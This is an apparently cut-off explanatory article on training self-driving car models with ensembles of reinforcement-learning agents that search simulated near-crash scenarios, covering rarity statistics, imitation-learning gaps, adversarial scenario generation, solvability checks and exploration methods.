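# Ensembles of reinforcement-learning agents for rare, dangerous driving situations

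## Why copying human drivers leaves gaps in rare dangerous situations

Developers of self-driving cars often train the driving model, the neural network that turns the car's observations into steering and speed commands, on recordings of people driving. This works well in ordinary traffic but much worse in near-crashes, partly because the recordings contain so few of them. One proposed remedy is an *ensemble of reinforcement-learning agents*, in which several programs learn to handle dangerous situations by trial and error in a simulator. The driving model then trains on the good solutions they find. When the programs choose different actions, engineers take this as a sign that the programs have had too little training in that situation. The approach combines several techniques, most of which researchers developed separately for other purposes.

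### How rare serious events are

NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, projects that about 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025 (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). That is 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or one every 91 million miles. Crashes of all kinds are more common, but still rare for any one car. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) put the average American driver's chance of a crash at about 1.9 in a million per mile, or one crash in roughly 530,000 miles.

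Unusual scenes that end without a crash happen more often, but a count at the robotaxi company Waymo suggests that they too make up a tiny share of driving. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs with automatic rules and a language model. The search criteria were broad and included construction zones, vehicles cutting in, animals or furniture on the road, and complicated junctions. Only 6,888 miles matched, about 0.1 per cent, and about 0.03 per cent remained after human reviewers discarded the ordinary scenes. The share in which somebody came close to harm is presumably smaller still, since a construction zone can be unusual without being dangerous. What counts as rare also depends on the dataset used for comparison. The dataset in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), a thousand scenes of nine seconds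 each, counts overtaking and night driving as rare events, along with accidents and road closures, because an older, widely used dataset contains little of the first two.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, coined the term "curse of rarity" for the problem that the events of interest are so improbable that most of the available data contain very little information about them. In driving, weather, road layout and the behaviour of other people also vary, so the few recordings of dangerous situations that do exist may have little in common.

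At each step of training a neural network, the training program draws a batch of clips, calculates how the network's parameters should change for each one, and averages those changes. If one clip in a million shows a near-crash and a batch holds a thousand clips, about 999 batches in every 1,000 contain no near-crash. When a batch does contain one, the change calculated from that clip is averaged with those from 999 others.

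Liu and Feng describe this in terms of variance, which measures how much the averaged correction changes from batch to batch. If ρ is the share of examples that show the rare event, the variance is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if only the rare examples contributed to the average. When ρ is one in a million, the variance is at least a million times as large. The proof assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing on average, and that the size of an example's correction does not depend on whether the example is rare. Neither assumption is exactly true of a driving model, which learns from ordinary clips how to keep its lane. But both are fairly reasonable for the part of training that concerns crashes, which is the part the theorem is relevant to.

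Training can show the network the rare examples more often, but existing methods of this kind handle imbalances of up to about a thousand to one, and the imbalance in safety-critical perception for driving often exceeds a million to one. Someone also has to decide which examples to use. Liu and Feng note in the 2022 version of their paper that crashes alone are not enough, because training also needs near-misses to provide successes to reinforce along with failures to penalise, and that even a crash recording contains many uneventful seconds. These problems get harder as cars become safer, because safer cars produce fewer failures to learn from.

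The rarity of dangerous situations also makes self-driving cars hard to test. If a fleet were exactly as safe as the average American driver and deaths occurred independently, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of driving 91 million miles without a death. Its makers could therefore learn almost nothing from such a record about whether the cars were better or worse than human drivers. Liu and Feng estimate that a proper comparison in natural traffic would take hundreds of millions of miles. Engineers can stage dangerous scenarios instead, but many existing methods handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

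### What copying leaves out

*Imitation learning* trains a model to reproduce an expert's behaviour. In its simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, each training example pairs a situation with the action the human took in it. Training adjusts the model until it assigns a high probability to the human's action in each recorded situation. The result is a *policy*, a rule that turns what the vehicle observes into an action.

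Suppose a policy trained to copy human drivers steers slightly too little on a bend. A second later the car is 20 centimetres further out than any human driver was at that spot, so the policy has to choose its next action in a position that its data barely cover. That action is likely to be a little worse, and the car drifts further. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that one mistake can lead to observations quite unlike those in the expert's demonstrations, and that errors then compound, in the worst case with the square of the number of steps. This mismatch between the situations in training and those the policy brings about is usually called *covariate shift*. According to *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023), a cloned agent that has drifted away from the demonstrated states has not learned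 how to return to them. A policy can also copy the expert's lapses, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025).

Covariate shift would be a problem even if crashes were common, but their rarity makes it worse. Good drivers brake early and keep their distance, so they leave few recordings of anyone getting out of trouble. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert driving in general mostly shows normal conditions and seldom a recovery from an unsafe state. Cloning also gives the policy no measure of consequences, because it penalises departures from the human's action whether or not they would cause a collision.

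### Learning by trial and error

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error instead of copying human drivers. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) gives an example set at a junction in the traffic simulator SUMO. A 12-metre truck starts 200 metres from a crossing where it must give way, and obstacles beside the road hide some of the cross traffic. The program that controls the truck is the *agent*. Once a second it receives the *state*, which is the position, speed and heading of the truck and of every vehicle in view within 200 metres. It then picks one of three *actions*, "stop", "cruise" or "go". The simulator moves the traffic forward by one second and returns a *reward*, which is +10 when the truck has crossed, −10 when it hits another vehicle or comes too close to one, and 0 otherwise. One simulated run from start to end is a *rollout*.

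The agent chooses actions using its *value estimate*, a prediction of the total future reward that follows an action in a given state. These estimates start out arbitrary. After each second, training moves the prediction towards a better-informed figure, which is the reward the agent has just received plus its estimate for the state it has now reached. Hoel and colleagues ran three million of these one-second steps, about 35 days of simulated driving, before testing each agent on 1,000 new runs. Because simulated collisions hurt nobody, the agent can gather experience that would be irresponsible to collect with a fleet of real cars.

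What the agent learns depends heavily on the reward. In this set-up, each second of delay multiplies a future reward by 0.95, to encourage the truck to cross quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that waiting takes the truck safely across in 20 seconds. The value of waiting is 10 × 0.95²⁰, or about 3.6. Suppose also that going at once has a 90 per cent chance of taking the truck across in 10 seconds and a 10 per cent chance of a crash after 5 seconds. The value of going is 0.9 × 10 × 0.95¹⁰ − 0.1 × 10 × 0.95⁵, or about 4.6, so the agent goes, even though it will crash about one time in ten. The experiment produced a similar result. In light traffic, agents that maximised average reward collided in nearly 11 per cent of test runs, though Hoel and colleagues had deliberately raised this rate by making the other cars ignore the truck. When they trained an agent to give more weight to bad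 outcomes, collisions fell to 0.1 per cent and the average crossing time rose from 16 seconds to 24.

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), a study from Waymo and Google, provides the best early evidence that trial and error can fill the gaps left by copying. Lu, Fu and colleagues trained policies on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A separate model graded each segment by how likely an existing planner was to crash or nearly crash when driving it again in simulation. The policy that only copied human drivers did well on easy segments and much worse on hard ones. A policy that combined copying with a simple reward, based on distance from other vehicles and the road edge, had over 38 per cent fewer failures (collisions or leaving the road) on the hardest segments. Reinforcement learning alone did worse than the combination and produced swerving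 and abrupt acceleration.

The cloned policy became significantly worse when trained on only the hardest 1 per cent of segments, while the combined policy did not. Collecting recordings of rare situations and copying them is therefore not enough by itself, because imitation needs a lot of data to infer what people are trying to do. The test was limited, since other road users replayed their recorded movements without reacting to the car, and no run lasted longer than ten seconds.

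Reinforcement learning also suffers from the curse of rarity. In realistic simulated traffic, almost no action leads to a crash, so the crash-related reward is nearly always zero and the agent has little to learn from. Liu and Feng list this sparse reward among the main obstacles to learning safe decisions. The sparsity is a strong reason to start the agents in situations that are already dangerous.

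### Several agents, and two kinds of uncertainty

A single agent produces a value estimate for every situation, including situations missing from its training. An *ensemble* helps to show which estimates are based on experience. It consists of several models, called *members*, trained for the same task with deliberate differences. Hoel and colleagues used ten members. Each started with different random parameters and stored each new experience with probability one half, so no two learned from quite the same driving. Each member also included a random network that stays fixed during training, which helps keep the members' estimates apart in unfamiliar situations. Training pulls the estimates towards the same number where the members have plenty of experience, but the estimates vary widely elsewhere.

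That scatter is a sign of *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of training experience and can be reduced with more data. At the junction, the agents had trained with cross traffic whose desired speed never exceeded 15 metres per second. A car approaching at 23 metres per second was new to them, and their estimates disagreed. Practice with fast cars would bring the estimates closer together. In *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) also found high disagreement in situations that had occurred only rarely in training, which helps in deciding what the agents should practise next.

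*Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from chance in the situation itself. A car may or may not be about to emerge from behind the obstacle at the junction, and no amount of training will let the truck predict which. Ten experienced ensemble members might all predict the same one-in-ten chance of a collision. Their agreement would mean that the estimate is accurate, but the crossing would still be dangerous.

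### The process from start to finish

The process begins with a *hard case*, a situation where the current driving model fails or is likely to fail. Engineers load it into a simulator, and several agents search by trial and error for a safe way through. The engineers compare the agents' actions and value estimates to see where the agents agree and where they lack experience. The engineers keep the good rollouts as *demonstrations*, recorded sequences of situations and actions, and train the driving model to reproduce them. Then they test the new model on similar situations, including some it has not trained on.

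Published systems usually contain only some of these steps. Lu and colleagues selected hard cases, but they trained one agent at a time and used that agent as the finished driving policy. Hoel and colleagues used disagreement within an ensemble to trigger a cautious fallback, but they didn't train a further model on the solutions. Abouelazm and colleagues gave one agent several output branches, each trained on different experience, and let the agent query an expert policy when its uncertainty was high. They added the expert's actions to the agent's own training data, so the agent that searched for solutions was again the finished driving policy.

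## Choosing hard situations and checking that they can be solved

A driving situation is useful for practice if the current model handles it badly and a better driver could handle it well. Engineers find candidates by searching recorded driving for failures, by altering recorded scenes until the model fails, or by training other road users in the simulator to cause collisions. All these methods can produce crashes that no driver could have avoided, so engineers also need a way to tell which situations can be handled safely.

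### Searching driving logs for failures

The most direct way to find hard situations is to run the current model on recorded ones and note where it does badly. Lu and colleagues did something similar when they graded their San Francisco segments by how likely a planner was to crash in them. But a single failure is weak evidence of a real flaw in the model, because it may come from a wrong label or a coincidence that will never recur.

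Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) presents Meteor, a tool for finding failures that recur. Mobileye makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and Meteor searches what the company describes as millions of hours of driving data. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) explains the steps. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, writes a description of about 120 words for each clip and scores the clip for visibility, rarity and complexity. When the model under study fails on a clip, Meteor proposes a cause, for example that the model gives too little weight to people whose head or legs are hidden. In that example, Meteor then searches the database for clips of partly hidden pedestrians and runs the model on them. If the error on these clips is much higher than the model's average error, Meteor accepts the proposed cause and passes the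 clips on for training.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also propose a different goal for training. Ordinary training minimises average error, which a rare situation such as a fallen motorcyclist facing traffic barely affects, even if the model fails every time. They would instead minimise

max over *s* of the average error on variations of *s*,

where *s* is a type of situation that can be put into words. The maximum picks out the type that the model handles worst. Averaging within each type keeps one mislabelled clip from dominating the result.

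Some types are so rare that even a large database holds few examples. For these, a second tool, Genario, generates photorealistic synthetic versions with different weather, lighting, obstacles and road layouts. The company wrote both posts, and neither reports how much the tools improved a driving model. Many of their examples are failures of recognition, such as a missed pedestrian or overlooked debris. Practice at steering and braking would do little to help a car that hasn't detected the obstacle, so engineers would have to separate these failures from poor choices of action before giving the cases to reinforcement-learning agents.

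### Altering recorded scenes

Many ordinary recorded scenes would become dangerous with a small change. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduced STRIVE, a method that looks for such changes. It takes an eight-second clip of real traffic, keeps the first two seconds as recorded and alters how the other vehicles move in the remaining six.

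A neural network trained on ordinary traffic represents each vehicle's future movement as a short list of numbers, and can turn any such list back into a physically possible path. A search program adjusts the lists to bring another vehicle closer to the car under test, with a penalty for movements that the network rates as unlikely. The program relaxes this penalty for the vehicle nearest to causing a collision, because the network learned from traffic without collisions and so rates movements that lead to one as unlikely. A simple rule-based planner collided in 27.4 per cent of the altered scenes, compared with 1.2 per cent of the originals.

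STRIVE can change only the vehicles already in the clip. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Critical Scenario Generation Via Reinforcement Learning Based Editing*, trained a reinforcement-learning agent to edit the whole scene. The agent's state is the map and the vehicles' positions and paths. At each step, it can shift a vehicle's path or replace it with a new one, add a vehicle, block a patch of road as a parked bus would, or stop editing. The software rejects impossible edits, such as placing a new vehicle on top of an existing one. The agent receives a reward or penalty for the plausibility of each edit, and a final reward for the risk in the finished scene.

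The editor measures risk by counting the safe driving plans the car has left, with fewer plans meaning higher risk. Earlier systems often used the smallest distance between the car and another vehicle. The editor starts from a fixed list of plans, which can come from grouping similar paths in recorded data, and checks each one for collisions. Suppose the car is closing on a slow lorry and can carry on, move left or move right. Only the two lane changes are safe. If the agent adds a vehicle that blocks the left lane, the number of safe plans falls from two to one, but the smallest distance stays the same if the lorry is still the closest object.

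The agent receives a penalty if it leaves no safe plan, because such a scene would be useless for testing. The check covers only three plans, so it might penalize the agent for a solvable scene, such as one where all three plans fail but hard braking combined with a slight swerve would succeed.

To keep the edits plausible, Liu and colleagues trained another network to compress real vehicle movements and reconstruct them. The network reconstructs familiar movements accurately and strange ones poorly, so a large reconstruction error lowers the reward for an edit. A rule also keeps newly added vehicles in their lanes and at a reasonable distance from others.

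Planners collided in 7.8 per cent of the edited scenes, compared with 4.3 per cent of scenes from STRIVE. Both rates are far below the 27.4 per cent that Rempe and colleagues reported, partly because Liu and colleagues skipped STRIVE's initial step of discarding unpromising clips. The edited scenes also contained slightly fewer traffic violations, at 1.6 per cent compared with 2.1 per cent.

Most of the improvement came from the wider choice of edits. A basic version of the agent reached a collision rate of 3.2 per cent. Letting it add vehicles raised the rate to 5.6 per cent, and letting it replace paths raised the rate to 7.1 per cent. The risk measure added the last 0.7 percentage points. Liu and colleagues did not train a planner on the edited scenes, so their results do not show whether the scenes are useful for training.

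### Training road users to cause collisions

In an altered scene, the other vehicles usually follow paths fixed in advance. A trained adversary can respond to what the car does. Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl (2024), in *CRASH*, put two cars on a simulated two-lane highway, one of them the car under test and the other an adversary that learns to hit it. Each run starts from one of eight relative positions, such as the adversary behind and to the left. At every step the adversary's reward is

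*r* = 400*c* + 4*x* + *y*,

where *c* is 1 if the cars collide and 0 otherwise. The terms *x* and *y* depend on the time to collision along and across the road. They are positive when the adversary is closing in and negative when it is moving away.

The two smaller reward terms address sparse rewards, which also hamper driving agents. When only collisions earned a reward, an adversary that always started behind the car quickly learned to speed up and ram it, but learning was much slower when runs began from all eight positions. With the full reward, adversaries caused a crash in 97 per cent of runs against a rule-based planner and 90 per cent against one trained by reinforcement learning.

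Kulkarni and colleagues then trained the car to avoid the adversary, trained a new adversary against the improved car, and repeated this for five rounds. When each side practised only against its latest opponent, the car lost earlier skills. After the fifth round it crashed in 20 per cent of runs against the newest adversary, but in 58 to 62 per cent against each of the four older ones.

Drawing opponents at random from all previous versions worked better. The car's average crash rate across the adversaries fell from 64 to 38 per cent, although all of the improvement came by the second round. Choosing stronger opponents more often, using a chess-style rating, barely changed the average, which was 56 per cent before training and 58 per cent after. The stored adversaries provided variety, but Kulkarni and colleagues did not compare the adversaries' predictions to measure uncertainty, as one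 would with an ensemble.

In this experiment every collision counts as a success for the adversary, even when the adversary rear-ends the tested car. Nobody checked how many crashes were avoidable, so the remaining 38 per cent may include many that no training could prevent. Kulkarni and colleagues plan to reward the adversary for crashes where the tested car is clearly at fault.

A stricter definition of success can rule out ramming. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) required its adversary to cause an accident among the other vehicles while staying safe itself. In engineering, *falsification* means deliberately searching for conditions under which a system breaks its safety requirements. The paper compared reinforcement learning with cross-entropy search, which samples many manoeuvres from a template and gradually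 concentrates on the kinds that come closest to causing a failure.

Which method found more failures depended on the traffic. In 1,000 samples on a multi-lane highway, reinforcement learning found about 155 failures and cross-entropy search about 118. With a line of vehicles in a single lane, reinforcement learning found about 104 and cross-entropy search about 528. Reinforcement learning also took longer per simulation (7.2 seconds against 2.2 on the multi-lane highway), so if each sample is one simulation, cross-entropy search found about two and a half times as many failures per second even on the highway. Reinforcement learning's manoeuvres looked somewhat more like ordinary driving, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Cross-entropy search, the older method, therefore seems the better choice for simple manoeuvres that fit a template.

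### Why the case must have a solution

If an agent practises in a situation where every action ends in a collision, none of its rollouts can show how to avoid the crash. The practice may also do harm, because every action leads to the collision penalty, which lowers the agent's value estimates for that situation and the ones leading up to it. Neural networks generalize to similar inputs, so the agent may start to slow down whenever a car drives alongside, even though very few of those cars would swerve into it.

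Small details can determine whether a case is solvable. Suppose a pedestrian appears 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). If the car brakes at 8 m/s², it needs 15² ÷ (2 × 8), or about 14 metres, to stop. It therefore still hits the pedestrian, at √(15² − 2 × 8 × 12), or about 5.7 m/s, which is much better than hitting them at full speed.

The car might instead steer around the pedestrian. At a steady 15 metres per second, it covers the 12 metres in 0.8 seconds. To move 1.5 metres sideways in that time, it needs a sideways acceleration of 2 × 1.5 ÷ 0.8², or about 4.7 m/s², which tyres that can brake at 8 m/s² can probably provide. By then the car is moving sideways at nearly 4 metres per second, and it needs about another 1.5 metres of sideways room to straighten out at the same acceleration. The manoeuvre may be possible if the next lane is free.

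The calculation ignores reaction time, the delay before steering takes effect, and the pedestrian's own movement. If the car takes 0.2 seconds to react, it travels 3 metres before it starts to brake or steer. Braking then leads to an impact at 9 metres per second, and swerving requires a sideways acceleration of about 8.3 m/s², slightly more than the grip assumed for braking. Steering delay leaves even less time, because sideways acceleration takes time to build up. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in 0.8 seconds, which could nearly clear the car's path or take the pedestrian into the lane the car is swerving towards.

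If one agent completes the swerve, its rollout proves that the simulated case is solvable, though a real car might still fail if the simulator models the tyres or delays incorrectly. If every agent fails, the case may still be solvable, because the agents might all have learned to brake and never tried the other lane.

Rempe and colleagues discarded the scenes in which they could find no escape path. Their rule-based planner still crashed in most of the remaining head-on cases under every setting they tried, because it could not change lanes. If they had judged solvability by that planner alone, they would also have discarded the cases that exposed its main weakness.

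Whether a situation counts as solvable also depends on what information the agent has. An agent with access to the position of a pedestrian hidden behind a van can slow down before a real car would have any reason to. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) therefore uses a narrower definition of solvable, in which the car must be able to escape after continuing its original actions for a reaction delay. The program that finds the escape path still has access to the attacker's later movements. As a further check, the paper tests a fixed braking response that does not use this information.

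### Filtering out unavoidable crashes

After one search creates a collision, STRIVE runs a second to check whether the tested car could have avoided it. The second search keeps the other vehicles on their dangerous paths and adjusts the tested car's path until the car avoids them. If the search fails, Rempe and colleagues discard the scene. They found a solution in 86.8 per cent of the collisions involving the rule-based planner, and in 82.4 per cent of those involving a car that replayed its recorded path. Collisions from behind most often had no solution, since the following driver is usually at fault.

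*CriticalScenes* (2026) excludes rear-end collisions. Its software adds a threat to a recorded drive so that the original path leads to a crash, then generates a braking or swerving path that avoids it. This path serves as a demonstration, so no agent has to search for one. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) uses only attacks that leave the car a feasible response, and also replays each altered scene with an expert controller driving.

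Another test needs less computation because it uses only speeds and distances. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) classes a collision as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the two seconds before impact, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to one side or enough clear road to stop at 6.5 m/s² with 1.5 metres to spare. In the pedestrian example, either condition can class an unavoidable collision as avoidable. The car may not be able to reach the free space at its side in 0.8 seconds. The road may also have looked clear two seconds before impact, when the pedestrian had not yet stepped out and the car had no reason to brake. *Teach-to-Crash* treats the result as weak evidence.

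Engineers can also build solvability into the adversary's training, so that fewer impossible cases arise. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, estimate the set of states from which the car could still stay safe, which they call the *largest feasible region*. For a state *s*, they define

*V*(*s*) = min over driving policies of the max over time of *h*,

where *h* is −1 while every other vehicle is farther away than a set distance, and a positive number when one is closer. For each policy, the maximum picks out the worst moment of the drive. The minimum then picks out the policy whose worst moment is least bad. If *V*(*s*) is zero or less, at least one policy keeps a safe distance throughout.

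Nobody can try every policy, so Chen and colleagues trained a network to estimate *V* from stored drives by several driving programs. They then trained an adversary in the CARLA simulator. The adversary earns rewards for aggressive driving while the car is inside the estimated region. When the car leaves the region or is about to, training pushes the adversary to reduce the danger.

At junctions in one simulated town, the tested car crashed in 5.0 per cent of runs against this adversary, compared with 37.5 per cent against an adversary trained without the limit. Near-misses were still more common than in the simulator's standard traffic, which suggests that the lower crash rate doesn't simply reflect a gentler opponent. But the limit was far from perfect, as the measured frequency of states classed as infeasible fell only from 35.6 to 31.1 per cent. These states include close approaches as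 well as certain crashes, which may be why this figure is so much higher than the collision rate. Chen and colleagues report that the estimated region changes with the training settings, which they attribute mainly to a shortage of data.

A filter can also be too strict. *SaFeR* (2026) warns that overly cautious limits on the adversary produce cases that are feasible but too easy. *ScenePilot* (2026) therefore trains its adversary to target a narrow band of situations that are physically survivable but that the current driving policy can't handle. As the policy improves, these cases become easy, so engineers would have to generate new ones.

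Tuning a planner on hard cases can make its ordinary driving worse, even when those cases are solvable. When Rempe and colleagues tuned their planner on ordinary and altered scenes together, its collision rate fell from 68.6 to 51.4 per cent on hard cases but rose from 4.6 to 6.0 per cent on ordinary scenes. They then gave the planner separate settings for dangerous situations and trained a classifier to determine when to use them. The collision rate returned to 4.6 per cent on ordinary scenes and was 54.3 per cent on hard cases.

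## How several agents search for a safe way through

Once engineers have a hard case they believe is solvable, a single safe rollout gives the driving model an example to copy. Several agents are more likely than one to produce such a rollout, provided they try different things.

### What differences between agents are worth

Suppose each agent has a 10 per cent chance of finding a safe way through a case. If ten agents succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent. Ten identical agents would all make the same attempt, so their combined chance would still be 10 per cent.

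Most real ensembles probably fall somewhere in between, because some cases are hard for every agent. Suppose that half of all cases are ones no agent can solve, and that each agent independently has a 20 per cent chance of solving each of the others. The average agent still solves 10 per cent of cases. Ten agents together solve 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent, of the solvable half, which is about 45 per cent of all cases. Twenty agents solve only 49 per cent, whereas twenty fully independent agents with the same average would solve 88 per cent.

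The average success rate is 10 per cent in all these examples, so engineers can't use it to judge whether an ensemble is worth having. They have to run every member on the same set of cases and count the cases that at least one member solves. If the count is low, the cause may be something all the members share, such as the simulator, the reward or the list of permitted actions. Agents that can brake but not steer can't swerve around the pedestrian in the earlier example, however much their networks differ.

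Ten agents also use up to ten times as much computing as one, so a fair test compares them with a single agent that gets ten times as much practice.

### Ways to make the members differ

Hoel and colleagues made their ensemble members differ by giving each one its own random starting parameters, random sample of the experience (a technique statisticians call the *bootstrap*) and fixed random network.

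Members that differ only in these ways still have the same goal, so their estimates should converge as they gain experience. Engineers can instead vary the goal, for example by penalising one member more heavily for hard braking. Members with different rewards may keep choosing different actions even after long training. This adds variety to the search, but it also makes disagreement a poor sign that the members lack experience with a situation.

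Members can also specialise in different situations. R2SE (2025), for example, adds small networks to a driving model for particular kinds of hard case. Specialists may do better on their own cases, but each case then gets fewer attempts because most specialists have trained for other cases.

### Bootstrapped Q-learning with random priors

One well-known algorithm combines random starting parameters, resampled experience and fixed random networks. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) developed the first version in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) added the fixed networks in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

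In *Q-learning*, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the agent's value estimate for action *a* in state *s*, assuming that it acts as well as it can afterwards. In the ensemble version, the estimate of member *k* is

*Q*ₖ(*s*, *a*) = *f*ₖ(*s*, *a*) + β*p*ₖ(*s*, *a*).

Here *f*ₖ is a network that training adjusts. The *random prior* *p*ₖ is a network whose random parameters stay fixed, and the number β controls how much it contributes. The algorithm repeats three steps:

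1. At the start of a rollout, the program picks one member at random. That member drives until the rollout ends, and always takes the action with its own highest estimate.
2. After each action, the program records the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It then decides at random, separately for each member, whether to put the record in that member's memory.
3. Each member draws records from its memory and adjusts *f*ₖ so that *Q*ₖ(*s*, *a*) moves towards *r* + γ max *Q*ₖ(*s*′, *a*′). Here *r* is the recorded reward, *s*′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there. The discount γ was 0.95 in the junction example.

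Suppose the correct estimate for some action is 5, β is 1, and two members' priors contribute 2 and −3. If both members have plenty of experience with the action, training moves *f* to 3 in one member and to 8 in the other, so both estimates equal 5. In a state unlike any in their training data, *f* has not learned to cancel the priors, so the estimates will usually differ.

Random starting parameters alone are less reliable, because training on familiar states also changes a network's output in unfamiliar ones. If every reward so far has been zero, all the members may learn to predict zero everywhere, including for manoeuvres that none of them has tried. Resampling doesn't help, because every sample also contains only zero rewards. In driving, this problem is likely whenever the crash-related reward is sparse. The fixed priors keep the members' predictions different, but their effect depends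 on β. If β is too small, the members agree too early, and if it is too large, they need a lot of training to cancel their priors.

### Why one member drives for the whole rollout

Many single agents explore by usually taking the action they rate highest and occasionally taking a random one. This works badly when a solution needs several unusual actions in a row. Suppose a car chooses between "left", "straight" and "right" several times a second, and avoids a pedestrian only if it chooses "left" five times running. An agent that prefers "straight" and acts at random 10 per cent of the time has a 1 in 30 chance of choosing "left" at each decision, so it will choose "left" five times running about once in 24 million attempts. Even an agent that always acts at random will do so only about once in 243 attempts.

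Suppose one of ten ensemble members overestimates the value of steering left in this situation. When that member drives the whole rollout, it steers left at all five decisions, so the swerve occurs in about one rollout in ten. If the program instead picked a new member at each decision, and the other nine never steered left, the swerve would occur only once in 100,000 rollouts.

A member's preference tends to last because a neural network usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs, and the scene changes little between decisions. Training can also spread a preference to earlier decisions. If a member overrates the empty lane to the left, step 3 raises its estimates for the actions that lead there, so it will drive into the lane and test the estimate. The estimate falls if the member hits something, and if it gets through safely, the other members can also learn from the records of that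 rollout.

But these early preferences are random, so none of the ten members may start with a useful one. A real swerve also requires the car to straighten out at the right moment, which makes a lucky first attempt much less likely than in this example. The argument for using one member per rollout is therefore strongest when a manoeuvre is simple but must be sustained for some time.

### Trying the actions that members disagree about

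The ensemble can also choose each action together and deliberately favour actions whose value is uncertain. Lee, Laskin and colleagues (2021), in *SUNRISE*, select the action with the largest

*Q*_mean(*s*, *a*) + λ*Q*_std(*s*, *a*),

where *Q*_mean is the average of the members' estimates, *Q*_std is their standard deviation, and λ determines how much the disagreement counts.

Suppose five members estimate the value of braking at −5, −6, −6, −6 and −7, and the value of swerving at −10, −10, −10, −10 and 5. Braking has the better average, −6 against −7, but the estimates for swerving vary more, with a standard deviation of 6 compared with about 0.6. With λ set to 1, braking scores about −5.4 and swerving scores −1, so the car swerves. If the swerve keeps failing, the estimate of 5 falls, the disagreement shrinks, and the car goes back to braking. This is a sensible way to explore in a simulator,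 where crashes are harmless, but it would be dangerous to choose actions this way on a road.

*SUNRISE* also reduces the effect of unreliable estimates during training. When the members disagree about the value of the next state, it gives the corresponding correction a lower weight, between 0.5 and 1. Lee and colleagues tested the method on standard control tasks and Atari games, not on driving.

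Disagreement can also serve as a reward. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) train several networks to predict what will happen after an action, and reward the agent when the networks' predictions differ. The agent seeks out situations that the networks can't yet predict consistently. As the networks learn, their predictions converge and the reward declines, so the agent moves on to other situations.

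Khanzada and Kwon (2025) applied this idea to driving in *InDRiVE*. Their agent learns a *world model*, a network that predicts how the simulated scene will develop. In the first stage of training, an ensemble of predictors supplies the exploration reward, and the agent receives no reward for staying in its lane or avoiding collisions. Khanzada and Kwon then adapted the agent to those tasks in the CARLA simulator. They report that it had higher success rates and fewer infractions than two versions of Dreamer, an established method that also learns a world model, and needed fewer training steps.

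The members of this ensemble only predict the scene, so a single agent still does the driving. That agent's reward favours unfamiliar situations, safe or not, so in a hard case an unusual crash could earn as much reward as a narrow escape. To find safe demonstrations, engineers would have to combine the exploration reward with one for avoiding harm or, as *InDRiVE* does, use it only in an early stage.

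### Penalising an agent for copying another

Random differences may still leave all the members with much the same strategy. Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and colleagues (2022), in *Automatically Learning Fallback Strategies with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios*, address this by training two agents at the same time. The first learns from the ordinary reward, and the second receives a penalty if it drives too much like the first.

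The test case is a left turn across oncoming traffic, with the car and the oncoming vehicles starting at 20 metres per second. The car's path is fixed, so the agent controls only its acceleration, which ranges from −4 to 2 m/s². The agent loses 0.1 points for each step and 5 for a collision. The quickest solution is to speed up and pass in front of the first oncoming vehicle. A slower one is to brake and pass through a gap between vehicles.

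At the end of each rollout, the second agent receives the extra reward

−α / (*M* + δ),

where *M* measures the difference between the two agents' driving. Lecerf and colleagues compare how often each agent drives at each speed and add up the differences. *M* is therefore 0 if the two distributions of speed match exactly and 2 if they don't overlap at all. With α set to 1 and δ to 0.1, an exact copy costs 10 points. At an *M* of 0.8 the penalty is only about 1.1 points, and at 1.4 it is about 0.7.

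After 300,000 training steps each, the first agent had learned to pass in front of the traffic and the second to slow down and use the gap. Lecerf and colleagues then increased the collision distance around the first oncoming vehicle by 50 per cent to simulate a less accurate sensor. Passing in front now led to a collision, while slowing down remained safe.

The result depended on the size of the penalty, α. When α was too small, the second agent learned the fast strategy too. Lecerf and colleagues note that the agent neglects the task if α is too large. A large penalty could be especially harmful in a hard case with only one safe solution, because the second agent might do better by crashing in a new way than by copying the first agent.

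Engineers also have to decide which differences count. Speed was a good choice for this turn, but swerves to the left and right at the same speed would count as identical, so for the pedestrian case *M* would have to include the car's position across the road. With more agents, each new one must differ from all the earlier ones, so ten agents require 45 comparisons.

The test used only one additional agent and one junction. Lecerf and colleagues also found that the slow strategy was easier to discover than the fast one, so engineers might have obtained the slow one with less computation by saving early versions of the first agent. The penalty would be more useful where an ordinary agent never tries the alternative strategy.

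### The curse of diversity

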